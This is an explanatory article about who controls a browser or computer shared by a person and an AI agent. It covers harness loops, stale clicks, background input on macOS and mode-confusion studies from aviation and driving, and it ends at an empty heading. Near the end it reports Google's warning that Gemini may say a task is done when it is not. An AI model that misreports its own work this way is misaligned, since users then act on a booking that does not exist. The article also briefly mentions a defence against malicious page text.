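# Who is in control when a person and an AI agent share a browser or computer

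## How a person and an agent come to share a screen

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical interface by viewing the screen, clicking and typing. Because it uses the same buttons and fields as people, it can operate almost any program, and its user can reach the same button at the same moment. A shared session is a browser or desktop session in which both a person and an agent can act.

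Ordinary consumer products now offer such sessions. According to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, ChatGPT can work in desktop apps, in a browser inside its own app or in the user's regular Chrome, including on sites where the user is already signed in. The user and ChatGPT can see the same page in the built-in browser, and ChatGPT can wait while the user signs in, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. Google has put a comparable agent, auto browse, into Chrome.

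A person asks an agent to reserve a hotel room for 12 May. The agent opens the hotel's booking page and starts filling in the form while the person watches, or half-watches, on the same screen. Either of them can change the date or click the "Book" button.

### The agent loop

The AI model inside the agent connects to the browser only through a second piece of software, the harness. Google's developer documentation for Gemini divides the work into four steps. First, the harness sends the model the user's request and a screenshot. The model then analyzes the screenshot and replies with a proposed action, such as a click. Next, the harness performs the action. Finally, it takes a new screenshot and sends that to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* calls this cycle the "agent loop".

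The proposed click is only a position, which Gemini gives as coordinates on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000. The harness scales them to the real window, so a click at (450, 120) in a window 1,440 pixels wide and 900 high lands on pixel (648, 108). If the date field was there in the screenshot and a banner has since pushed the page down, the harness clicks on whatever is there now. Windows also open, close and move while the agent is still reasoning, which *OpenGCUA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-source agent system from Alibaba, lists among the problems of real computers that prepared benchmarks don't fully capture. A stale action is one that was valid on the screen the agent saw but is no longer valid when the harness carries it out. The observation-to-action gap is the time between the screenshot and the action.

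In the simplest form of the loop, the agent takes one action per screenshot, but current systems often depart from this. Claude can return a batch of actions in a single reply, such as a click on the date field, the text "12 May" and a request for a screenshot, and the harness runs them in order. The typing action has no coordinate, so the text goes to the input focus, the window or field that is receiving keystrokes at that moment. If the person clicks into another field between the agent's click and its typing, the text goes there instead, and the harness can still report "OK" to the model because the typing itself worked. Because one batch can complete several steps, Anthropic tells developers who want a person to confirm consequential actions to check before each action in the batch. A harness that checked only once per reply could fill in the date and click "Book" after a single approval.

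OpenGCUA goes further by letting the model write short programs with loops and conditions and decide whether it needs a new screenshot. On 82 tasks from OSWorld-v2, a benchmark of desktop work, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra scored higher this way and needed 33.5 model calls per task, compared with 102.1 when it could send only batches of clicks and keystrokes. In one run, a single 64-line program updated the status of 29 sales leads. The drawback for a person at the same machine is that more can happen between one screenshot and the next. A program can check the page as it runs, and some of the recorded programs did, but it can make only the checks the model wrote into it beforehand.

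### Why the person also touches the screen

Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people doing 400 web tasks with an agent called CowPilot. The researchers set half of the tasks and the participants chose the rest. The person took an average of 1.6 of the 8.7 steps on the set tasks and 0.9 of the 7.0 steps on the chosen ones. People stepped in when the agent picked the wrong element, got stuck in a loop or ignored a condition such as a price limit, and when its actions made them realize they had never mentioned a preference. The agent could not handle some page elements, including drop-down menus and captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. Some participants stopped the agent early because they feared a mistake they could not undo.

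These rates come from one research agent and largely from short look-up tasks, so they are a poor guide to how often people interrupt late-2026 products. The reasons people interrupt probably carry over better, because someone who sees 21 May wrongly entered in the date field will want to fix it, however good the agent usually is.

Other steps are left to the person by design. When ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer, reaches a supported sign-in page, it pauses for the user to enter a password, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. It also asks for confirmation before it makes a payment or confirms a booking. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Gemini may ask the person to take over and do the clicking for some steps, such as final payment or accepting terms of service. For others, such as submitting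 a web form, it aims to ask for confirmation and then continue. Gemini could therefore handle a "Book" button either way, depending on whether the button charges a card or only sends a reservation. Google also warns that Gemini sometimes asks the person to take over a step it could do itself.

A person may also want to use the computer for something that doesn't involve the agent. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a basic condition of agents on people's own machines, so an agent can't assume that it alone controls the pointer, the keyboard or the focused window, or that its own actions caused every change on the screen.

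### Input control, task control and view

In a shared session, "control" can refer to three things, which different parties can hold at any moment. The party with input control is the one whose clicks and keystrokes reach the application. The party with task control decides the next step of the task. View belongs to anyone who can see the screen, including an agent that is receiving screenshots.

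When an agent asks for confirmation, the person has task control while the agent keeps input control. For example, an agent fills in a hotel form and asks in the chat whether to go ahead. The person decides the next step by replying there, without touching the page. If they agree, the agent clicks "Book".

A sign-in reverses this by giving the person input control while the agent keeps most of the task control. The person types on a page the agent opened partway through the task, and the agent then continues with its own plan.

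A shared browser or computer can hide what is on screen from either the agent or the person. When a user enters a username and password in the sign-in form of OpenAI's cloud browser, the model cannot see them. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the harness of an earlier, now discontinued service captured no screenshots at all while the user controlled the browser. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can work on a Mac that its owner has locked. OpenAI's *Computer Use* says that Codex covers every display while the desktop is temporarily unlocked, so the agent can see the screen but a person sitting at the desk cannot.

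Task control is the hardest of these to see from outside. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, observe that the division of authority within an agent's work is often much less explicit than the result the user requested. "Get me a room for 12 May" may mean "book one" or "find one and show me". A stop button doesn't settle who has task control either. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes interruption, which halts the agent, from takeover, in which the person takes direct control of the environment. After an interruption, the agent no longer has input control, but what happens to a half-filled form may still be undecided.

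### Modes and the Escape key

A mode is a state of a system that determines how it interprets input. For example, the "a" key types "A" when Caps Lock is on and "a" when it is off. Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which mode the system is in, and a mode error is an action based on that belief.

The interface designer Jef Raskin (2002) tied the idea of modes to attention. He used "gesture" to mean an action that a person finishes without conscious thought once they have started it. Typing the letter "t" is a gesture for a beginner, while a practised typist can type the whole word "the" as one. By his definition, as reproduced on DePaul University's course page *Modes*, an interface is modal when its current state is not the user's "locus of attention" and it will respond to the same gesture in one of several ways depending on that state. An interface can therefore be modal for one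 person and not for another, or modal for the same person only once their attention has moved to something else.

Suppose the person in the hotel example opens the pop-up calendar under the date field, starts to change the date, then decides against it and presses Escape out of habit. If no agent is working, the browser receives the key, the calendar closes and the old date comes back.

If Claude is operating the same Mac through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, pressing Escape in any application aborts the agent's current action instead. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, the harness consumes the key press so that malicious text on a page can't use it to dismiss a dialog. The person's Escape therefore never reaches the calendar, which stays open. A second press presumably closes it, since there is no longer an agent to interrupt.

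In the third case, the person is writing a letter in another window and presses Escape to dismiss a spelling suggestion, just after the agent has clicked on the date field in the browser. Depending on how the product delivers clicks, the agent's click may have moved the input focus to the browser. If it did, and the product has no global stop key, the browser receives the keypress and cancels the date the agent was choosing.

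Raskin's conditions hold whenever the person is thinking about the date or the letter. Claude Code shows a notification the first time the agent uses the computer in each turn, with advice to press Escape to stop it. This makes the state visible, but the person's attention may still be elsewhere, and people miss mode changes that are in plain view. The problem is smaller in a text terminal than in the hotel's date field, which looks the same whoever is about to type in it. *Terminal Is All You Need* (2026) points out that the command prompt marks the turn boundary unambiguously, because the user holds the initiative by default and the agent gives it back on finishing.

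An automation surprise is an action by an automated system that its user did not expect. Mode errors are a common cause, but either can occur without the other. A person who expects a confirmation request and instead sees the agent click "Book" has had an automation surprise without pressing anything. If someone presses Escape and cancels the agent's date selection without realising it, they have made a mode error and may never find out. Both terms are older than computer-use agents, and the confusion can be about who is steering. In October 2024 the New Zealand navy's survey ship Manawanui ran onto a reef off Samoa and sank. An official inquiry found that the bridge crew had failed to recognise that the autopilot was on.

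### When nobody acts, and when both do

Confusion about who is in control can cause two opposite problems. In one, the person and the agent each leave the next step to the other, so neither acts. ChatGPT can keep working in OpenAI's cloud browser after the user leaves the conversation or shuts their computer, but it pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. The user may believe it is booking a hotel room when it has stopped at "Book" to wait for confirmation. The same can happen after a takeover. In Chrome, a person who clicks "Take over task" to correct a date must then click "Resume" or "Give back task" before Gemini continues. Someone who fixes the date and returns to their e-mail may assume that the agent needed only the correction. In both cases, the hotel page may look normal.

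In the other error, the person and the agent both act as if they had control. The person sees the wrong date and starts to correct it, while the agent, working from a screenshot taken before the correction, clicks "Book". Each action was reasonable given the screen each had last seen, but together they may reserve a room for a date neither chose, such as one the person had only half typed.

The first error usually wastes time, though the person can also lose the room if someone else takes it. The second can produce a booking that is hard to reverse, so a designer has reason to guard against it first. But guarding against the second error can cause the first. When OpenAI's Codex is using a locked Mac, any local keyboard or pointer input makes it relock the machine, and it doesn't use the Mac again until the owner unlocks it by hand. This is a sensible defence against a stranger at the desk,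 but it also lets a colleague who nudges the mouse halt a task that the owner, who is elsewhere, believes is still running.

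## How the agent's clicks and keystrokes reach the computer

When the model proposes a click on the hotel's date field, the harness has to turn the proposal into input that the browser will accept. It can use the person's own pointer and keyboard, send input to background windows on the same desktop, work in a tab of the person's browser, or operate a remote browser or separate desktop session. The person and the agent share less in some of these arrangements than in others:

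| Arrangement | Pointer and input focus | Clipboard | Files | Logins | App state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person's own pointer and keyboard | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Background windows, same desktop | Separate, unless both use the same app | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Tab in the person's browser | Separate, unless both use the same tab | Shared if the agent copies or pastes | Downloads, plus uploads if the person allows them | Shared | Separate pages, same cookies and site data |
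| Remote browser | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate, except for what the website stores |
| Separate desktop session, same computer | Separate | Shared in some products | Partly or fully shared | Depends on the product | Mostly separate, but some apps can't run twice |

### The person's own pointer and keyboard

The most direct method is to imitate the mouse and keyboard. A program on a Mac can insert a mouse event, a short record such as "left button down at this position", into the stream of events from the physical mouse. macOS then handles it like any other click. *Inside macOS window internals* (Bonacci, 2026), written for Cua, a company that makes software for computer-use agents, explains that the visible pointer also jumps to the clicked position. OpenAI gives developers sample code that controls a desktop through PyAutoGUI, a Python library that moves the pointer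 and presses keys.

The person and the agent then share one pointer and one input focus. If the person is typing a letter when the agent clicks the date field in the hotel form, the next few words of the letter may end up in the form.

Codex worked this way when OpenAI brought its computer use to Windows in May 2026. It moved the pointer, took over the foreground and could not run in the background while the person worked, according to The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex’s Computer Use* (2026). Vaughan (2026), in *Codex Computer Use on Windows*, says the agent has to work in the foreground because it relies on screenshots of the visible screen. Vaughan concludes that OpenAI intends people to leave the machine to Codex and follow along from a phone or a second computer.

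Claude's background mode works only on Macs, KNTS reports in *Claude Code can now use your Mac in the background*. Mac users can also hand over the screen with a setting named "Full control". According to Anthropic, when Claude isn't working in the background, it hides the person's other windows so that it interacts only with the approved app, and by default they return when it finishes. This makes a stray click on the letter unlikely, but someone who comes back to the desk halfway through won't see the letter on the screen.

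### Background windows on the same desktop

In April 2026 OpenAI announced background computer use for the Mac. According to its *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026), Codex would click and type "with its own cursor", and several agents could work at once without disturbing the person's other apps. 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude’s computer use to run in the background on Mac* reported that Anthropic followed later that year.

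According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Claude works in background windows by default on macOS 15 or later and leaves the person's pointer and keyboard alone. If a task needs the full screen, Claude asks permission the first time this happens in a session, so it may take over the screen again in that session without asking.

This arrangement separates little besides the pointer and the focus. Claude works in the person's real apps, with the person's files and logins, and Anthropic warns that no sandbox (a barrier limiting what a program can reach) separates Claude from those apps. An action in one app can also open another. If Claude clicks a link in an e-mail program, the link may open in Chrome even if the person never approved Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the window from opening, so the person may be looking at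 a page that Claude opened but cannot see.

The person and the agent can also interfere with each other through the clipboard. OpenAI says Codex can interact with clipboard state in the app it operates, and macOS normally keeps one general clipboard for all of a user's apps. Suppose the person copies a paragraph of the letter and the agent then copies a booking reference. Unless the harness restores the old contents, the person's next paste puts the reference in the letter.

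OpenAI also tells people to have Codex use a different browser if they want to keep browsing while it works, probably because of how background input reaches the computer.

### How background input works on macOS

The most detailed public explanations come from outside developers who rebuilt the feature. Bonacci released the open-source Cua Driver a week after OpenAI's announcement. About a month later, Bridge, which makes a similar agent, described its own version in *macOS can support two cursors at the same time* and disputed parts of Bonacci's account. The two projects show that background control is possible and how it can work, but Codex and Claude may do it differently.

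Suppose the person's letter is in the front window and the agent has the hotel page open in a browser window behind it. The harness first has to find the date field without bringing the browser forward. It can capture an image of just that window or read the window's accessibility tree, the list of buttons, fields and labels that apps expose to screen readers. By default, Cua Driver gives the model both the image and the tree.

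The harness can then operate many controls without the mouse. The accessibility interface lets one program send another a request to press a particular button or put text into a particular field. The app carries out the request internally, so the pointer doesn't move and the window stays where it is. Both projects prefer this method where it works. Bridge found it dependable in Apple's own apps, such as TextEdit and Finder, but unreliable in Chrome when Chrome is in the background.

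So the harness may need to simulate a click on the hotel page. It builds a mouse event and addresses it to one running program, called a process, by its ID number. The event goes straight into that program's queue, bypassing the stream from the physical mouse, and the real pointer stays over the letter. The harness can send keystrokes the same way.

Many apps ignore a click if their window isn't active, which is the hardest part of controlling an app in the background. Activating a window normally makes the app treat it as focused and makes macOS bring it to the front. Background control requires the app to treat the window as focused without macOS bringing it to the front.

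Bonacci borrowed a technique from yabai, a program for arranging windows on a Mac. The driver sends one message to the app in front and another to the target app. Together they make the target active but leave its window where it was. Bridge first installs a filter that keeps the front app from receiving the message that it has lost focus. It then sends the target an activation message and a click in the middle of its window. The real click can then open the hotel's calendar behind the letter.

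A Mac normally lights up the red, yellow and green buttons only on the active window. In Bridge's demonstration, the buttons are lit on both Apple Music and Chrome at once, so a person can't tell from the buttons which of the two windows will receive their typing.

The second cursor plays no part in delivering the click. Bridge calls it "visual theater" because the harness can operate the window without drawing anything. Cua Driver also draws its own cursor. A drawn cursor may show where the agent last clicked, but an agent that sets the date through the accessibility interface doesn't need a screen position, so the cursor can stay still while the agent works. The person can't block the agent by holding the real pointer over the drawn one.

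The addressing also suggests why OpenAI recommends a second browser. Keystrokes sent this way are addressed to a program, and a person's two Chrome windows usually belong to the same program. If the person types a search in one window while the agent fills in the hotel form in the other, Chrome receives both sets of keystrokes and has to determine which window has the focus. If the agent uses Safari instead, the two sets go to different programs.

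### Where background input breaks down

Some apps accept input only from the stream that carries real mouse events. Bonacci's examples are Blender (a 3D graphics program), Unity and games. To click in one of these apps, Cua Driver briefly brings the app to the front, and the person's pointer jumps.

Chrome converts a simulated right-click on web content into a left-click, so an agent trying to open a link's menu may follow the link instead.

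Hidden windows can also leave the agent with outdated information. Chrome, and the many desktop apps built on the same browser technology, stop updating their accessibility trees when other windows cover them. Cua Driver keeps the tree current through an undocumented Apple function. In a harness without a similar fix, the agent could act on a date field that has since moved or disappeared. The person would not see the change either, because the letter covers the page.

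Bridge's activation click carries a small risk. The first click in an inactive window usually only activates it, but if an app also responds to that click, the click could press whatever is in the middle of the window. Bridge already avoids the top-left corner, where the close button works even in an inactive window.

The two projects disagree about which parts are necessary. Bonacci found that Chrome dropped clicks sent through Apple's public function but accepted them through a private one after a decoy click just off the screen. Bridge found that the public function was enough and that Bonacci's activation method was unstable. Both projects depend on behavior that Apple doesn't document, and Bridge suspects that some of it is due to bugs, so an update to macOS or Chrome could change what works. An agent that stayed in the background yesterday may not do so in every app today.

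### A tab in the person's browser

Browsers already keep pages separate, so an agent working in a tab needs fewer workarounds. Chrome's debugging interface can send clicks and keystrokes to a single tab without moving the system pointer, and OpenAI's extension may ask for access to that interface during installation, according to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*. The extension groups the tabs for each conversation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT* listing in the Chrome Web Store, updated on 2 December 2026, describes work in the background "without ever taking over your active browsing session". The extension also runs in Edge, Brave and Opera.

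In Google's auto browse, an icon marks the tab that Gemini is using. Google also says that auto browse works across the person's open tabs, so the icon doesn't mean Gemini is limited to that tab. Chrome records the sites Gemini visits in the person's own history, with an icon beside them.

The agent's tab has its own page and its own focused field, but it shares the browser profile's cookies, logins and settings with the person's tabs. The hotel's website therefore treats the person and the agent as the same customer. If the site keeps one unfinished booking per customer, the person could change the dates in the agent's booking by looking at prices for 19 May in a second tab. If the person signs out in one tab, the agent will usually be signed out in the other.

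Files are easier to keep separate from the agent. OpenAI's extension can upload a file from the computer only after the person turns on a separate Chrome setting, and ChatGPT asks before it downloads or uploads anything.

The browsers built into OpenAI's and Anthropic's desktop apps have their own cookies and none of the logins saved in the person's Chrome. Anthropic recommends its built-in browser for sites that don't require the person to be signed in, and its Chrome extension when Claude should act as the person. With two browsers on one computer, the agent can easily be signed in to a different account from the one the person intends, and OpenAI tells users to check the active account before letting ChatGPT continue.

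### A remote browser

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent worked in a virtual browser that the person could take over from a menu. OpenAI has since withdrawn the service and now directs people to the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, its product for longer tasks.

According to OpenAI, the cloud browser runs on a separate computer and doesn't use the person's open tabs, saved passwords, extensions or existing logins. Nothing the person types on their own computer can accidentally end up in a date field the agent is filling in. To interact with the agent's page, they have to open a link that ChatGPT provides.

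Once the person has signed in to the hotel's site through the cloud browser, ChatGPT can use that login for later tasks until it expires or the person clears it. The login is separate from any in the person's own browser, so signing out there may not end it. Some websites also block the cloud browser but work normally in the person's own.

### Picture-in-picture, an older separate session

Office automation had the same problem before computer-use agents existed. UiPath sells software robots that carry out scripted steps in ordinary programs. In "attended" automation, the robot runs on an employee's computer while the employee is there. UiPath's *Deep Dive With PiP* explains that the employee often couldn't use the computer during a run, because doing so could break the workflow.

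UiPath's 2020.4 release introduced *Picture-In-Picture (Experimental)*, which ran the robot in an isolated Windows session that the employee could watch in a window. Microsoft put a similar mode for Power Automate into public preview in January 2024, according to its *View attended desktop flow runs using picture-in-picture execution mode*.

A second session gave the robot its own pointer and focus, but the two sessions still interfered with each other. UiPath's *Known Issues and Limitations* lists a shared clipboard, Office files that the robot couldn't use while the employee had them open, and browser profiles that worked in only one session at a time. Programs set to start with Windows also opened a second copy in the robot's session. With the Cisco AnyConnect network client, the second copy disconnected the first, which cut the employee off from the company's systems.

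Microsoft's *Run desktop flows in picture-in-picture* compares the two versions of picture-in-picture that the company now offers. One uses a full second Windows session and supports mouse clicks, typing and screenshots. The other, still in preview, uses a virtual desktop within the employee's existing session and supports none of these, so the automation has to operate controls through software interfaces. An agent that works from screenshots and clicks would need the first version. The employee can also set the second Windows session's window to "View only", which blocks their input.

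The agent workspace, which Microsoft has released only as a preview, is a newer Windows version of the same idea for AI agents. It runs in a separate Windows session alongside the person's, according to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features*. The agent also has its own user account, which helps distinguish its actions from the person's in the system's records. It can still reach some of the person's folders, such as Documents and Downloads, according to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025). The person and the agent can therefore open the same spreadsheet from different desktops.

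### Work that happens out of sight

Putting the agent on a separate computer works well against accidental input. A person writing a letter can't type into the agent's browser by mistake, and the agent can't take the focus away from the letter.

The drawback of the cloud browser is that the person sees less of the agent's work. On a shared screen, they can see from a half-filled hotel form that the agent has started booking. Suppose instead that ChatGPT is working in the cloud browser and waiting for permission to click "Book". The person opens the hotel's site on a laptop, finds no booking and reserves a room. Later they see ChatGPT's request on their phone, assume it is for the same reservation and approve it. They now have two rooms, although neither they nor the agent interfered with the other's input.

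Closing the view can mislead people in the same way, because someone used to ordinary programs could reasonably think it ends the run. In Microsoft's virtual-desktop mode, the close button ends only the connection to the desktop, and the automation continues until it finishes or the person stops it.

A marked tab is probably the best compromise for a task that needs the person's existing logins. It keeps the agent's typing out of the letter and leaves the work one click away. A remote browser suits longer tasks that the person doesn't plan to touch, provided that the person can clearly tell from its confirmation requests what has already happened.

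People don't always choose the arrangement, and it can change partway through a task. Claude first tries a connector (a direct link to a service such as Gmail), then a browser, and operates the screen only if neither works. Codex can switch between its own browser and the person's Chrome. On a Mac, a task that began in background windows may later need the full screen. A person could safely type a letter before that switch, but afterwards their keystrokes may go to the agent's window. The arrangement is therefore a mode, and a person can be wrong about which mode is active even when they know an agent is running.

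## How the screen shows who is in control, and why people miss it

Agent products use several signals to show that an agent is working. At launch, Chrome put a glow around the tab that Gemini was using and marked it with a cursor-and-sparkle badge, according to 9to5Google's *Chrome rolling out Gemini 3-powered ‘auto browse’ with Google AI Pro*. A second mark at the top right of the window showed that auto browse was active, and a side panel listed Gemini's steps. When Gemini needs the person to do something, Chrome shows a notification at the top of the browser, where the person can click "Check your task", according to Google.

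Claude Code shows a notification about the Escape key and another when Claude is done, according to Anthropic. Codex's cursors on the Mac can wiggle while the model is thinking, according to MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature*. The wiggle is useful because the hotel page stays still whether the agent is thinking or has stopped.

Most of these signals show that an agent is active, but much less about whose input will count. Claude Code's first notification reads "Claude is using your computer · press Esc to stop". This explains what Esc does, but not where the next word the person types will go. Chrome's buttons are more informative. "Take over task" implies that Gemini has input control, and "Give back task" implies that the person has it. However, "Take over task" is on the agent's tab, while "Give back task" is in the Gemini chat.

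It is even harder to tell whether the agent can see the screen. Claude Code leaves its own terminal window out of the screenshots, so the person can see a window that the agent can't, and Anthropic's description doesn't suggest that the window is marked. OpenAI's earlier agents had a "watch mode" for sensitive sites such as e-mail and banking. It required the person to supervise and paused the agent's regular screenshots, according to *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, which examined 22 agent systems. The name describes what the person has to do, but a user could easily think it means that the agent is watching them.

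### Pilots who looked at the label and did nothing

Airline pilots have worked with automation of this kind for decades. An airliner's automation has many modes, which the cockpit displays show as short labels. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, used "mode awareness" to mean a supervisor's ability to track and anticipate what an automated system does. To test it, they had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen had experience flying this aircraft, and six were finishing their training on it.

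Just before takeoff, Sarter and Woods asked each pilot how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. The autothrottle controls engine thrust. Below 64 knots it pushes the throttles forward again if the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left this step out, and only three of them realized their mistake when asked directly. One of the four who answered correctly thought the step was just standard procedure and didn't know what it prevented. Sarter and Woods concluded that 65% of the pilots were unaware that the autothrottle was controlling thrust. This measures what the pilots understood when asked, which may not match what they would do on a runway.

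A pilot can miss a mode by not looking at its label or by looking and not understanding it. A 2007 study by Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens used eye tracking to tell these apart. The 20 pilots were ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, according to a talk Mumaw gave after the team had collected the data (*What's it doing now?*, 2000). They flew for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, while the researchers artificially changed some of the mode labels to see whether the pilots would notice.

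In one part of the flight, the aircraft was cruising in a mode labelled VNAV ALT, in which it would not start its descent at the planned point. The pilots needed VNAV PTH. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that only four of the 20 pilots made sure they had it. Nine of the other 16 looked at the VNAV ALT label and did nothing. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised.

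A brighter label might have helped the seven pilots who apparently never looked at it, but probably not the nine who did. Mumaw and Billman suggest that those nine either didn't take in which version of VNAV was active or didn't know how the versions differed. Throughout the flight, the pilots monitored basic values such as speed and altitude much more than the mode labels.

### Drivers who thought the car was steering

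A partly automated car is more like a shared session, because the driver can take control at any moment by touching the controls, and may do so by accident. In *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, Banks, Eriksson and colleagues watched 12 people each drive a Tesla Model S for about 40 minutes on public roads in England. The car's Autopilot steered and controlled the speed while the driver supervised, and a safety driver sat alongside.

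Four of the drivers misjudged the mode, one of them twice, each time believing that Autopilot was on when it was off. One driver held both hands just off the wheel to see whether the car would leave the main road by itself. A small push on the wheel had already switched Autopilot off, so for a moment nobody was steering. When the car didn't turn, the driver took the wheel and told the safety driver not to worry, still unaware of the mistake. Another driver tried to switch Autopilot on, failed, and let go of the wheel, although the display showed that the car was in manual mode.

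The car's warnings give a rough idea of how well a silent message works. When a driver's hands had been off the wheel for 60 seconds, the display showed a message to hold it. This happened 20 times, to 11 of the 12 drivers. Seven times, the driver still hadn't responded 15 seconds later and the car sounded a tone, which worked in most cases. The researchers prompted the drivers to switch modes during the trip, so these numbers don't measure how often people make such mistakes on an ordinary drive.

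### Why people miss a signal in plain view

Mumaw's talk listed three concerns about cockpits. The panel where pilots select a mode is separate from the display that shows the active mode, some modes change without input from the pilot, and pilots get no clear guidance on how to monitor the displays. Badly placed signals and unrequested mode changes can also affect a person typing on a shared computer, as can several other problems in the flight and driving studies.

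The most obvious reason people miss the signs of who is in control is their position on the screen. Someone typing a date looks at the date field or the keyboard, while Chrome's badge is on the tab and its list of steps is in a side panel. These are only inches away, much closer than the instruments in a cockpit, but people can still miss them. Mumaw and Billman cite a well-known experiment in which almost half the viewers, who had to follow part of the action in a video, failed to notice someone dressed as a gorilla walking through the scene.

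An agent's cursor is the best-placed indicator because it is right beside the field the agent is changing. But if the agent is working in a background window, the person's letter may cover both the cursor and the field. Placement is probably a bigger problem on a computer than in a cockpit, because monitoring is part of a pilot's job, while a person who delegates a hotel booking usually does so to avoid watching it.

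The problem of unrequested mode changes in cockpits applies almost unchanged to a browser or computer shared with an AI agent. According to Sarter and Woods, early cockpit automation changed mode only when a pilot told it to, but later systems also changed mode when the aircraft reached a preset altitude or to prevent an unsafe condition. Even a deliberate input could have an unexpected effect. Before a 1990 crash at Bangalore, a pilot selected a lower altitude. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude, this also activated a mode that reduced the engines to idle. The crew didn't discover this until ten seconds before impact. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot expected no mode change and so may not have checked the labels closely.

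An agent on a computer also changes state by itself. It may finish, ask for help or, in Claude's case, move from background windows to the full screen while the person is mid-sentence. The person can also cause a change without meaning to. In Chrome, closing the agent's tab stops the task, so someone tidying their tabs could stop Gemini partway through a hotel booking without realizing it. Sarter and Woods add that a mode is harder to track when several people use a system and any of them can change it without the others' consent. An agent in a shared session can change the mode in the same way.

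The same label can also stand for different states. Sarter and Woods describe an airliner in which pilots set either a rate or an angle of descent on the same display. A rate of 2,500 feet per minute looked almost identical to an angle of 2.5 degrees, so the pilot had to check a separate indication to know which was active.

Claude Code has a milder version of this problem. Only one session at a time can use the computer, and it keeps that access until it exits, even if its task ended earlier. A second session that tries gets an error naming the first, and the error is the same whether the first session is clicking or has been idle for an hour. "Check your task" in Chrome is also ambiguous, because Gemini may need an approval, permission to sign in or someone to take over. This matters less, since the person can click to find out.

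A signal can also come too late or disappear too early. In the 747 simulator, the wrong mode had no visible effect until the aircraft reached the point where it should have descended. On a computer, a person may believe that the agent has stopped and see no sign otherwise until it clicks "Book". Claude's first notification comes at the right time, but it appears only once per turn, however many actions follow. Someone who was away from the screen may come back after it has gone. If Claude has taken over the full screen, the missing windows are a better clue.

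A list of steps can also fall behind when the agent runs a batch of actions or a program. If the harness adds to the list only when the model replies, the list may still show "entering date" after the agent has moved on to the payment page.

### The belief a person starts with

People also judge who is in control by what they already believe. In *Perceived Agency During Agent-Avatar Control Transitions in Virtual Reality*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to interview virtual characters. Before each interview, the researchers truthfully told participants whether a human or a computer was controlling the character. In two of the four interviews, control switched between the human and the computer without announcement after the second of five questions.

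The participants' judgments afterwards matched what they had been told at the start about who was in control. The researchers then told them that a switch was possible and had them watch recordings while moving a slider between "Real Human" and "Computer Program". Their ratings still did not change significantly after a switch in either direction. The switches were hard to detect because the human followed the same scripts as the recorded computer responses. The experiment therefore resembles a shared session in which the person has missed the indicator, or there isn't one, and relies on what they last knew.

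Zhang and colleagues didn't test on-screen indicators for computer-use agents. *On the Regulatory Potential* analyzed the design of such indicators but didn't test them on users. Neither reports how often people at a computer mistake an agent's mode, and we can't simply use the rates from cockpits and cars instead. A pilot has to learn many more modes than a Chrome user, but also has much more training.

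### Telling five states apart

Even a person who looks straight at the signals can tell an agent's states apart only if the signals differ. The table compares the signals that Google, Anthropic and 9to5Google describe for five of these states.

| State | Gemini in Chrome | Claude Code on a Mac | What a user could mistake it for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acting | Glowing tab with a badge, mark at top right, list of steps | Notification at the start of computer use in a turn; other apps hidden during full-screen work | Paused, while the agent is thinking |
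| Waiting for approval | Notification at the top of the browser, "Check your task" | Prompt in the terminal, for example when Claude needs a new app | Acting, if the person is looking elsewhere |
| Paused | "Resume" or "Give back task" in the Gemini chat | No separate pause described; Escape stops Claude | Person in control |
| Person in control | "Resume" or "Give back task" in the Gemini chat | Hidden apps return | Finished |
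| Finished | Gemini confirms that the task is done | A second notification; hidden apps return | Stopped early |

In Chrome, a user could probably tell whether the agent is acting or waiting, as long as the browser is in view. A notification at the top of the browser is little use when the user has a letter open in a window that covers it.

A paused task and a takeover are harder to tell apart. Google lists "Resume" and "Give back task" as alternative buttons for restarting a task, without specifying which state each belongs to. Confusing the two states does little harm when the person is only correcting a date, because Gemini needs a click before it continues in either case. It matters more when the person types a card number, because they may assume that a takeover also stops Gemini from seeing the page. Google doesn't explain in its takeover instructions what Gemini can see in the meantime,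 and none of the signals in the table shows it.

A task that only looks finished can cause the most trouble. Google warns that Gemini may confirm that a task is done when it isn't, so the person could close the laptop believing they have a hotel room for 12 May. A booking number from the hotel is better evidence than anything in the Gemini chat, because it comes from the system that holds the reservation.

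With Claude Code, the hidden apps come back when Claude finishes its turn or when someone presses Escape. A person who returns and sees all their windows can tell that Claude is no longer using the full screen, but not whether it completed the task, since a colleague may have pressed Escape.

### What a clearer signal can fix

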